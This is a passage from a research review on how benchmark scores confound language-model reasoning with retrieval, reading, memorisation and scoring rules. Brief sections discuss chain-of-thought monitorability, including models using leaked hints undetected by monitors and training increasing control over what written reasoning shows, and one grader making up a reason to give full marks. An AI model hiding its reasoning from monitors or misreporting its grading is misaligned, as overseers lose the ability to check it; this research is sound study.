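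The remaining 9% is also unclear. Mo and colleagues sometimes describe the fact as absent from the paragraph and sometimes as present but not extracted. The first would be a defect in the benchmark and the second a reading failure. They favour absence because, in a search of other passages containing the answer, only about 2% of cases turned up one that stated the needed fact. But a gold paragraph may imply a fact without stating it, and the judge was somewhat strict. Its verdict differed from that of human annotators on 16 of 200 examples, and in 12 of those it rejected evidence they had accepted.

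Reranking a larger set of search results raised accuracy by 25.3 points where the gold paragraph had been missing, but further retrieval made almost no difference where the system already had it. The second result doesn't settle which explanation is correct, since both predict it. Another search can't help if the fact isn't in the documents or if the model has already failed to read it.

For HotpotQA, the problem is small under either explanation. Across 1,000 bridge questions, 3.1% of hops had a gold paragraph but no usable fact with keyword search, and 4.5% did with semantic search. Retrieval mattered more, since an extra search at every hop raised the system's HotpotQA accuracy from 48.1% to 57.1%.

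### Two facts among eighteen documents

Giving the model every document removes search as a cause of error, but the model still has to find the relevant facts in the text. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* tested this with 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. In one MuSiQue example, the question is which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace belongs to. One document describes Dane as being from Eldon, Missouri, and another places Eldon in Miller County.

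The researchers divided the 18 positions into a beginning, a middle and an end, with six documents each, and moved the gold documents around without changing the questions or the required inference. The exact-match score of Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, fell from 29.7% with both gold documents at the beginning to 18.7% with both in the middle. The distance between the two documents within a section made little difference.

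With one document at the beginning and one in the middle, Ministral scored 21.5%. The paper calls this the "weakest link effect", meaning that performance falls to the level of the less visible fact. That name is slightly too strong, because 21.5% is about halfway between the score for the lower-scoring position, 18.7%, and the average for the two positions, 24.2%. Some shortfall from the average is also expected whenever a question needs both facts. If the chance of noticing each document depended only on its position, the expected score would be the geometric mean, √(29.7 × 18.7), or 23.6%. The other four models showed smaller position effects in some cases, but they also did worse when a needed document was in a position they tended to overlook.

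To test whether the models could combine the facts once they were directed to them, the researchers added an instruction that named the two gold documents by number. When both documents were at the end, this raised MuSiQue scores by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, which is good evidence that many errors came from overlooking documents. The instruction also makes the task easier by reducing 18 candidates to two, so the researchers treat the gain as an upper estimate.

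The finding that reasoning models do as well with all the documents as with only the gold ones comes from one model, Qwen3 8B in thinking mode, on NeoQA, whose questions are about invented news events. Thinking made distractor documents less harmful, but the paper's appendix reports that on MuSiQue they still lowered this model's score, and that naming the gold documents raised it by 2.6 to 5.4 points.

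### Position and length in larger models

Document position matters less for the largest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one document containing the answer among 20 and moved it between five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3 1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, all without extended thinking. These questions needed only one document, so the test doesn't measure how often a model misses one of two linked facts. The losses can add up if both facts are in positions where they are a little harder to notice.

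A long input can lower performance even when nothing in it is misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the drop. Having the model repeat the evidence first helped, presumably because it could then work from a short text.

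HotpotQA's ten paragraphs are short by current standards, so length should have little effect on results from the original benchmark. Length becomes a confound when researchers add hundreds of paragraphs to make the questions harder. On *RECON* (2026), a benchmark on the long memory records of AI agents, accuracy fell from 54.2% when models had only the relevant evidence to 14.8% when they had every entry in the context.

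Recent models differ a lot in how well they read search results. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared models' answers from the gold pages of long visual documents with their answers from three retrieved pages. When those three included all the gold pages, the Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their gold-page results. When a gold page was missing, the gap was 35 to 39 points. For these models, most of the loss came from search.

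The older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash models lost 19.9 and 25.9 points, respectively, even when every gold page was present. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Checking only whether the system found or cited the right page would not have detected these misreadings.

### Is overlooking a fact a reasoning failure?

Researchers disagree about where reading ends and reasoning begins. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, counts an error as a reasoning failure only if the agent finds the evidence and reads it correctly but fails to derive the answer. On this view, a model that overlooks the document about Eldon has a reading problem, because it might have reached a sound conclusion if it had picked up the fact. The gains from naming the gold documents support this view.

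The opposing argument is that in a multi-hop question, finding the second fact depends on reasoning from the first. The question about Lloyd Dane doesn't mention Eldon, so the Eldon document looks as irrelevant as the distractors until the model works out that Dane came from there. A model that passes over it may have read every document accurately but failed to realise what it needed to look for. Telling the model to use that document therefore removes part of the reasoning it would have had to do.

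Both views are right about different errors. The question names Dane, so overlooking the document about him is a reading failure. If the model overlooks the Eldon document, researchers can ask it directly which county Eldon is in, keeping the same 18 documents in the same order. A wrong answer would indicate trouble finding or reading the fact, while a right answer would suggest that the model could read it but didn't connect it to the original question. Bhuiya and colleagues found many cases of the second kind, where Llama 2 13B answered both hops correctly when asked separately but failed on the full question.

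The disagreement matters less for position effects. Moving a document doesn't change which conclusion follows from it, so a score that changes with the document's position partly measures something other than reasoning quality, whether we call the underlying weakness poor reading or poor reasoning.

### What a gold-only test isolates

Researchers usually rule out the effects of search and distractor paragraphs by giving the model only the gold paragraphs. In such a test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.5% on two-hop MuSiQue questions, compared with an average of 23.3% when the same two paragraphs were among 18. A reader who saw only the second figure might blame poor reasoning for the 17 points lost to the longer context.

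The remaining 59.5% doesn't measure failed inference either. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* scores answers by exact match and estimates that more lenient scoring would raise MuSiQue accuracy by roughly 8 to 15 points. Some gold answers may also be disputable, and the model can misread a fact even in a short text.

*DocScope* (2026) tried to remove reading errors as well by giving models first the gold pages of long documents, then the relevant regions of those pages, and finally the individual facts. The facts produced the largest gain in accuracy. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0% and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B scored 78.6%. That gap is better evidence of a difference in reasoning than one measured on whole pages. But a list of facts can contain part of the conclusion, as some of the lists in Lian and colleagues' CommonsenseQA experiment did.

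Nor does a gold-only test rule out right answers that come from memory, a single paragraph or a lucky guess.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, deals with part of the memory problem by testing the same questions with no evidence, with the full context, with retrieved passages and with the gold evidence alone. The share of the possible benefit that a model gets from the full context is then

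(S_full − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none),

where each S is the score under that condition. Suppose two models both score 60% with the full context and 90% with the gold paragraphs, but one scores 10% without any documents and the other 50%. The first has gained 50 of a possible 80 points from the documents, or 63%. The second has gained 10 of a possible 40, or 25%. Their ordinary scores are identical.

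Xia warns that the gold-only score is a reference point, not an upper limit. A model may do better with the full context, which can contain a helpful alias or neighbouring sentence that the annotated paragraphs leave out. The formula is also meaningless if the gold paragraphs don't raise the score above what the model gets without documents. And because the formula describes how scores change between conditions, it doesn't establish how the model reached any particular answer.

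The most serious limitation of a gold-only test is that it also removes some of the reasoning. Given only the two gold paragraphs for the North Star question, GPT-4o mini would not have seen the misleading passage about Nell or had to decide what to search for next. It might have answered correctly without being any better at distinguishing a contributor from a publisher.

*CoSearch* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model still writes its own queries, but the researchers move any returned documents that contain the gold answer to the top of the list before the model sees it. A better result at one step can improve the next query. However, the method mainly helps with the last hop. A passage that names Douglass as the publisher of The North Star might not mention Helen Pitts, so the method could leave it below the passage about Nell.

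## Does grading the written reasoning solve the problem?

A model's written reasoning might show whether it made a sound inference or a lucky guess, which a gold-only test can't show. In the North Star example, GPT-4o mini's searches showed that it had mistaken William Cooper Nell for the newspaper's publisher. If it had then come across Helen Pitts by luck, an answer score would have hidden the mistake, but a grader who checked each step could have caught it. Step grading therefore seems to offer a direct estimate of R, the share of items on which a model soundly makes the intended inference.

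Suppose a model writes that Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, that both had to be at school at the same time, and that Robert therefore had less time to get ready. A grader can check whether each step is true and necessary, and whether the conclusion follows. A remark that breakfast takes time, for example, would be true but unnecessary. The grader should also ask whether the answer depended on the steps, since the model might have chosen "Robert" whatever it wrote. Researchers test this by experiment because it can't be determined from reading the steps.

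### Right answers with faulty steps

In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) looked for answers that don't match the reasoning given for them. They tested three models on 50 items each from WinoGrande and two similar benchmarks. They counted a response as self-contradictory if every step was right but the answer was wrong, if any step was wrong but the answer was right, or if two steps contradicted each other.

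One of their examples comes from WinoBias, a set of Winograd-style sentences about people in different jobs. In it, a guard is a big fan of a writer because "he" was the best at writing romantic novels. The model's explanation is correct that the guard admires the writer's novels, but its answer is that "he" refers to the guard.

These are the WinoGrande results when the models answered first and explained afterwards:

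| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Accuracy | Self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | Six | 78% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 72% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | Six | 74% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 94% | 6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Six | 100% | 4% |

Claude 3 Opus got every item right with six examples, yet two of its 50 explanations were faulty. Across all the models and benchmarks, higher accuracy was associated with fewer contradictions (a correlation of −0.63), but GPT-3.5's results alone showed no clear link.

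Liu and colleagues then sorted the faults in 357 WinoGrande items. The most common was begging the question, which made up 62.4% of the self-contradictory cases for both GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The published percentages are identical for the two models in every category, so at least one set is probably a copying error. But begging the question was also GPT-3.5's most common fault on WinoBias.

It is debatable how serious this fault is. In one example, an analyst walked to a cashier because "she" needed to make a deposit, and the model explained that "she" is the analyst because the analyst needed to make the deposit. This explanation is circular, but it is also true, and many people would write the same thing. It leaves out that customers make deposits and cashiers take them, which the model may still have used. The models in the table also answered before explaining, so their explanations can't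 have produced the answers, although Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern when the reasoning came first.

For multi-hop questions, a grader can compare a model's steps with the documents the question is supposed to need. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They sampled 240 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark built on Wikipedia. They discarded a quarter of the 1,440 outputs because the supplied text didn't contain the answer.

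On MuSiQue, the larger models followed the intended chain exactly in 45–65% of cases while keeping fairly high accuracy. The gap between answer accuracy and chain accuracy was widest for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were very accurate. On HotpotQA, accuracy was also high, but models often used more documents than they needed. An extra document wastes effort but doesn't make the inference unsound. Chains are also labelled imperfect for using too few documents, even if one was enough, as with the founder of Kaiser Ventures. The share of imperfect chains therefore overstates how often the models reasoned badly.

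Arithmetic leaves less room for such disputes. Even so, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that right answers to grade-school maths problems often came with invalid steps, and more often on harder problems.

### An answer for every hop

To find out where chains break, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, produced 967 four-hop questions with a sub-question and answer for each hop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined questions from MuSiQue with new facts from Wikidata, and ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the results. One question asks which political party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of the author of *Candida*. It breaks down as follows:

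1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What country was Shaw a citizen of? Ireland.
3. How many different committees of three can a group of seven people form? 35.
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

Models answered without documents, choosing from four options. When they received each sub-question along with the right answers to the earlier ones, their accuracy was:

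| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written reasoning | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

Gu and colleagues attribute the drop at the fourth hop to the difficulty of combining several facts. But the last sub-question may also be harder in itself. In the *Candida* question, it requires a subtraction and the founding date of a party, while the second sub-question requires only Shaw's nationality.

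Errors spread along the chain, but only modestly. Without written reasoning, models got 33.0% of the fourth hops wrong when they had to build on their own earlier answers, compared with 28.3% when they had the correct ones. Most of the errors at that hop would therefore have occurred anyway. The multiple-choice format probably hides some of the effect of earlier errors. A model that wrongly answered that Shaw was English would still see Fine Gael, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin among the later options, and could infer from these Irish parties that the question was about Ireland.

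The most useful result for measuring reasoning comes from questions where a model got all four sub-questions right. The models' direct answers to these full questions were correct only about 60% of the time on average, so knowing the parts was not enough. Written reasoning raised accuracy on them by 21.9 points. The gain shrank as models got more sub-questions wrong, and disappeared once they got three of the four wrong. Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor", meaning that working in steps helps a model combine facts but can't replace missing ones.

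Written reasoning also caused a scoring problem. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.4% to 73.1%, but lowered its exact-match score on open-ended answers from 20.7% to 14.8%. The model's responses were long, and the scoring program often failed to find the final answer in them.

Omanic grades answers to sub-questions that people have already separated out, rather than the reasoning chain a model writes on its own, which may use different steps or never identify the right sub-questions.

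### Why commonsense steps are harder to grade

Omanic's method requires a question with an agreed list of steps, which few commonsense items have. For example, a model asked where all animals live can eliminate the moon, the zoo and the other wrong options, or start from the fact that every known habitat is on Earth. Both chains are sound, but one could score well below the other on Lian and colleagues' Knowledge Coverage Ratio, which relies on a single reference path. Even HotpotQA's supporting facts, which mark the sentences that matter, don't show how a model used those sentences.

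People also tend to leave out the assumption that decides a commonsense question. A model might write only that Robert woke later and so had less time. A strict grader would object that this doesn't follow unless the two boys' schools start at about the same time. A lenient grader would fill in that assumption and so do part of the reasoning the model was supposed to do. Neither grader can tell from the text whether the model took the starting time into account.

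A plausible justification is also easier to write when many reasons could support an answer. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) gave models hints, such as a leaked answer, and checked whether a monitor could tell when the models had used them. Detection depended more on the task, including whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning behind it, than on whether the model reasoned in writing. Usually, only a few valid derivations lead to a given maths answer. Many more reasons could support "have fun" as an answer to the question about watching a film with friends, so a model that picked it by association could easily add a sensible one.

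However, step grading has an advantage on such contested items. If a model writes that the friends have an evening to fill and therefore chooses "pass time", a grader can see that the conclusion follows from the assumption. A grader who checked only the final answer against the gold answer would give the model no credit.

### Did the written steps cause the answer?

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so its steps must at least have affected the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether steps affect the answer by planting errors in the reasoning of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that were difficult for earlier models).

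1. They kept questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, 7,691 in all.
2. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In the maths problems they changed a number or an operation. In the other tasks they inserted a false claim, for example by confidently asserting that a wrong option was correct.
3. They deleted everything after the altered step and had the model continue from there.
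4. They used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to help classify whether the model had ignored the error, openly corrected it, or carried it through to a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Reached a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

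The planted errors had little effect on easy tasks and much more on hard ones. Each of the five kinds of false claim did 12 to 24 points more damage on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, so the different errors used in the maths problems don't fully explain the gap. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps mostly don't affect the answer on easy tasks but start to determine it as tasks get harder. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, carried fewer of the errors through to its answers, and task difficulty affected it less.

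On easy tasks, a model that ignores a false step may have gone back to the question and recalculated, as a careful person would, in which case its own, correct step could still have influenced the original answer. The kind of error also seems to matter more than Jia and Mu suggest. On multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a false claim did so less than a quarter of the time.

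Some of the false claims state a wrong answer outright, and a model may copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) showed this on 150 commonsense items. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small Alibaba model, scored 82% when given a correct chain of reasoning and 10% when the chain ended with a conflicting answer. It scored 9% without a chain, so these items depended on information in the chain far more than typical CommonsenseQA questions do.

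Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, altered the model's internal state instead of its text. Qwen3 4B followed chains of two to six facts about invented names, writing down each intermediate name. They then changed one fact, ran the model again, and copied its internal state at the point where it wrote the new name. They inserted that state at the same step of the original run. If the answer depended on that step, it should have switched to one particular other name. The answer switched to that name for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the state at a random position.

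Editing the written name switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, the gap between text editing and the internal test was 11.4 points, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on the written steps. Part of the gap may come from the limits of their internal test, because even altering the internal state for the underlying fact switched the answer only 83% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, 54.8% of steps affected the answer in the internal test. This share fell from 68.4% on two-hop chains to 29.7% on six-hop chains.

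Gemma mostly didn't need its written steps for easy maths, while Qwen3 4B depended on them even for two-hop problems. This is probably because a model needs its written steps less when it has another way to reach the answer. Models can answer HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA questions in several other ways, including through memory and word association, so there is little basis for assuming that the written steps produced the answers.

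### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, were better at this. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the mean log-likelihood per token, so a lower value means better prediction. They found that some changes to model architecture helped too. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps.

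A short or incomplete chain is therefore becoming weaker evidence of bad reasoning in step grading. A model that silently works out that Shaw was Irish and then writes only "Fine Gael was founded in 1933" may have reasoned soundly at every step. Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. A chain with every expected step could therefore also become less informative.

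### How reliable are the graders?

Grading steps by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another model. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for self-contradictory reasoning in GPT-3.5's WinoBias explanations, its F1 was 0.522, compared with an average of 0.667 for four student volunteers on a sample from the same test set. GPT-4 also scored below a grader that flagged every explanation, which would have had an F1 of 0.535 because about 37% of the explanations were self-contradictory. On WinoGrande, GPT-4 beat this strategy for GPT-3.5's explanations (0.504 against 0.403) but not for Mistral's (0.484 against 0.494). On multi-hop questions, the model grader that Yadav and colleagues built matched human labels 50–75% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

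The expected answer has strongly influenced newer graders. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to expert-level physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the solutions in numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a genuine reasoning error.

Eight models then graded the solutions. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions a grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Their average score was 0.637 without the reference answer, where chance is 0.5. It rose to 0.796 when they were given the reference answer and warned that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. But the improvement came from comparing answers. The graders flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with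 wrong answers, but no more of those that reached the right answer through a faulty step.

Yeadon and colleagues confirmed this by giving graders false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong answer, graders flagged such solutions 66 percentage points less often than they did with the true reference. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged such solutions 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

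The same could easily happen with commonsense and multi-hop questions, where gold answers are often disputable. A grader told that the answer to the North Star question is Helen Pitts might find fault with a sound argument for Anna Murray, who was Douglass's wife while he published the paper. Withholding the gold answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because a grader can work out its own answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a grader that solved a maths problem from scratch, confirmed the final answer and passed a solution whose steps were scrambled. Another grader noticed that the order was wrong but made up a reason to give full marks.

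The grader's instructions also affect the results. Among responses that hadn't ended in a wrong answer, the share that Jia and Mu's grader labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% when they reworded its instructions in four ways. Human graders agree more on some judgements than on others. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first faulty one.

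An unreliable grader makes models look more alike than they are. If it flags a share s of faulty chains and passes a share t of sound ones, the share of chains it passes is

(1 − s) + R(s + t − 1).

Since balanced accuracy is (s + t)/2, a grader that scores 0.637 shrinks a true 10-point difference in R to 2.7 points. This assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates for both models, which may not hold if one writes more persuasively.

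### What step grading can correct

A good grader can lower both sources of error in the original formula for a model's score. It can refuse credit for some lucky guesses and contradictory explanations, which lowers g. It can also credit sound reasoning that ends in a defensible answer other than the gold one, or in the gold answer worded differently, which lowers m. Omanic's annotated hops also show which part of a question a model can't answer.

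Retrieval and reading errors still affect the written reasoning, because a model that never received the passage about Frederick Douglass can't write a correct step from it. Shortcuts that use only one paragraph are also hard to detect, because a model can find "pygmy chimpanzee" in the bonobo paragraph first, then add the sentence about the Lomako reserve to complete the explanation.

Memorization causes the same difficulty. A model that remembered "Mike Medavoy" from a leaked copy of the *UHF* question could write the same two true steps about Orion Pictures as a model that worked out the answer.

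## How do these confounds change which model looks better at reasoning?

Grading every step is slow, so most published comparisons of language models use only the final answers. Splitting the earlier formula a little further makes it easier to see how such comparisons go wrong. Let k be the chance that a model has the facts an item needs, r the chance that it draws the right conclusion when it has them, and s the chance that it gets the item right by a shortcut or a guess when it doesn't reason its way there. Then

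accuracy = kr + (1 − kr)s.

The product kr is what the earlier formula called R, the share of items with a sound inference, and s takes the place of g. Reasoning quality is r alone. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the facts (k) | 95% | 75% |
| Infers correctly from them (r) | 70% | 90% |
| Right by another route otherwise (s) | 60% | 40% |
| Points from sound inference, kr | 66.5 | 67.5 |
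| Points from other routes, (1 − kr)s | 20.1 | 13.0 |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 80.5% |

Model B reasons much better than Model A, but A scores six points higher. A's extra knowledge almost cancels out B's better reasoning, and A's better shortcuts put it ahead. If both models had the facts for 95% of the items, B would score 91.3% and outscore A.

One score can't determine three unknowns. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test, and we know only that s is between 20% and 60%. Then kr could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, and r anywhere from 50% to 100%. A second benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because it has its own unknown k and s.

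Shortcuts and guesses also make real differences in reasoning look smaller. Raising r by ten points raises accuracy by 10 × k(1 − s) points, which is 3.8 for model A. On WinoGrande, where a blind guess is right half the time, a ten-point improvement in reasoning can raise accuracy by about five points at most, unless a model does worse than guessing when its reasoning fails.

The formula simplifies in several ways. It assumes sound reasoning always earns the point, which isn't true of contested items. It gives s one value for all failures, although a model that has reasoned its way to a wrong option is less likely to get the item right by luck than one that lacked a fact. It treats k and r as separate, but GPT-4o mini never found Frederick Douglass's wife because it had already identified the wrong person as the publisher. And each model's r covers only the items for which it has the facts.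 If a small model knows mainly the facts behind easy questions, its r will be higher than it would be on the whole test.

### Size, training data, retrieval and prompts

Comparisons are most at risk when the models differ in k or s as well as r. Differences in size are one example, because a larger network can store more facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of open-weight Chinese models, says the smaller model, Flash, scored significantly lower than the larger one, Pro, on tests of knowledge, and attributes the gap to size. Yet at its highest reasoning setting, Flash beat the previous best open model on mathematical and coding problems. A benchmark that requires both facts and inference would mix these two results in one score. Varying the reasoning effort wouldn't separate them either, because both models also did better on the knowledge tests when they reasoned for longer.

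Training data can reverse which of two models looks better at reasoning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares NVIDIA's large base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, with four others. Nemotron came last of the five on WinoGrande (79.3%) but first on MATH, a set of competition problems (82.0%). GLM-4.5 came first on WinoGrande (85.2%) and last on MATH (57.6%). If both benchmarks were treated as measures of reasoning, each of these models would rank as both the best and the worst reasoner of the five. MATH is not a clean measure of reasoning either. NVIDIA added maths and code examples in a question-and-answer style late in pretraining, which may have helped on MATH without improving inference in general.

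Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) tested 16 base models with the same program and prompts, and their WinoGrande scores all lay between 61% and 71%. Olmo 3 7B scored 66.2% and the older OLMoE 66.0%, although Olmo 3 led by 21 points on grade-school maths and by 30 on BIG-Bench Hard. Falcon-H1 7B had the highest WinoGrande score, 71.2%, but scored 48% on the maths problems, compared with 86% for Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen3.5 9B also scored 1.3 points below the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on WinoGrande. With 1,267 items, one standard error is about 1.3 points, so this last difference may be chance.

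Vollmer's results for MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, show how the prompt affects model comparisons. When the models chose among lettered options, Qwen3.5 9B beat OLMoE by 23.8 points. In the cloze format, where a model completes the question with the text of an answer, the lead shrank to 7.4 points. Falcon-H1 trailed Qwen3.5 9B by four points with lettered options but led it by half a point in the cloze format. The models and questions were the same in both formats, so the models' knowledge and reasoning had not changed.

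In HotpotQA's full wiki setting, the retriever matters at least as much as the model. Searching repeatedly instead of once raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by more than 20 points, which is larger than the gap between many competing models. Researchers sometimes try to correct for this by looking only at questions where retrieval succeeded. *PRISM* (2025), which tests a retrieval system on HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks, reports that 53% of the wrong answers on MuSiQue came despite perfect retrieval, and attributes them to the model that wrote the answers. But it counted every answer that didn't exactly match the reference as wrong, so some of that 53% may be correct answers in different words.

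### Averages called "commonsense reasoning"

Commonsense benchmarks are old, but developers of open models still report them. NVIDIA reports WinoGrande, and *Olmo 3* (2025) includes it in its main tests of base models, with five solved examples in the prompt. *The COUNT* (2026), a paper on a pretraining method, includes WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA in its "commonsense" group. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) compares training runs by their average score on eight tests, including WinoGrande.

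The benchmarks are especially common in research on compression, which makes models smaller and cheaper to run by removing parts of the network or storing its numbers less precisely. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes WinoGrande and five other tests as commonly used for this purpose, and *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) uses both WinoGrande and CommonsenseQA. Researchers in this field often combine the scores into one number, but they don't agree on what it measures:

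- *Differentiable Bit-Widths* (2026) calls its average of eight tests "reasoning accuracy". The eight include RACE, which consists of reading-comprehension exams, and two versions of LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.
- *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) includes MMLU in its "common-sense reasoning" average.
- *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) refers to WinoGrande, HellaSwag and similar tests as "knowledge tasks" and keeps the word "reasoning" for maths and code.

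The choice of tests can affect what an average shows. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning* compares its own method with an older one, SliceGPT, by using each to remove a fifth of Llama 3.2 3B. The new method had the higher "common-sense reasoning" average, 54.9% to 53.5%. Almost a third of that advantage came from MMLU and less than a tenth from WinoGrande. SliceGPT lowered the original model's MMLU score by 14 points and its WinoGrande score by only 3. The average can't show whether the compressed model lost facts but kept most of its ability to infer, or whether WinoGrande is less sensitive to damage because guessing scores 50%.

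Compression researchers have good reason to use these benchmarks. They compare a model with a smaller copy of itself, so both have the same training data and have seen the same leaked questions, if any. They mostly want to know whether compression has damaged the model, and a fall in any of these scores is a useful warning, whatever caused it, though that doesn't justify calling the scores "reasoning accuracy". The scores are less useful for ranking two compression methods that are a point or two apart, because one may preserve memorised facts while the other preserves inference.

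### Scores at the floor and the ceiling

A benchmark can rank models only if there is room between the chance score and the highest attainable score. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) compares five small models that differ in how they represent their input. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, they scored from 18.4% to 21.1%, with standard errors of about 1.1 points. The same models scored well above chance on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, so they had some common sense that CommonsenseQA did not detect.

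*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports that Jev scored 88.2% on CommonsenseQA, with a 95% confidence interval from 86.4% to 90.0%. That interval includes the human score of 88.9% and overlaps the 89–93% estimated earlier for a perfect reasoner faced with contested items. A better reasoner than Jev might therefore score no higher. Jev's WinoGrande score of 91.4% is also within three points of the human score.

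HotpotQA looks as if it has more room, but this depends on how researchers match answers. Yun and colleagues, whose main subject was their invented-facts benchmark CRiT-QA, also tested ten models on HotpotQA's development set. Six of them scored as follows:

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.2 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.2 | 80.4 |
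| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52.0 | 65.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.6 | 63.5 |

The top four models are within 2.6 points of one another on exact match and 1.5 on F1, while switching from one score to the other moves each of them by 15 or 16 points. Among the weaker models, the choice of score affects how they compare. Qwen leads Mistral by 7.4 points on exact match but only 2.1 on F1, probably because Mistral adds extra words to more of its answers. On CRiT-QA itself, Yun and colleagues found Qwen slightly ahead on exact match and Mistral six points ahead on F1, so which of the two looks better at multi-hop reasoning there depends on the scoring rule.

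F1 is more lenient than exact match, but it also gives partial credit to wrong answers. One HotpotQA question asks which Mexican and American actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice. The gold answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so "Salma Hayek" gets no credit under exact match but an F1 of 0.8. In the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, "World's Best Defender" is wrong, but it shares two of its three words with the gold answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", and gets an F1 of 0.67.

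### Wrong and open-ended gold answers

The actress example comes from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, an audit of 15 benchmarks by Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025). They drew 250 questions from HotpotQA, had several leading models answer them, and read every question themselves where at least one model disagreed with the gold answer. They corrected wrong gold answers, listed acceptable alternatives, and removed questions that were contradictory, badly flawed or open to too many answers.

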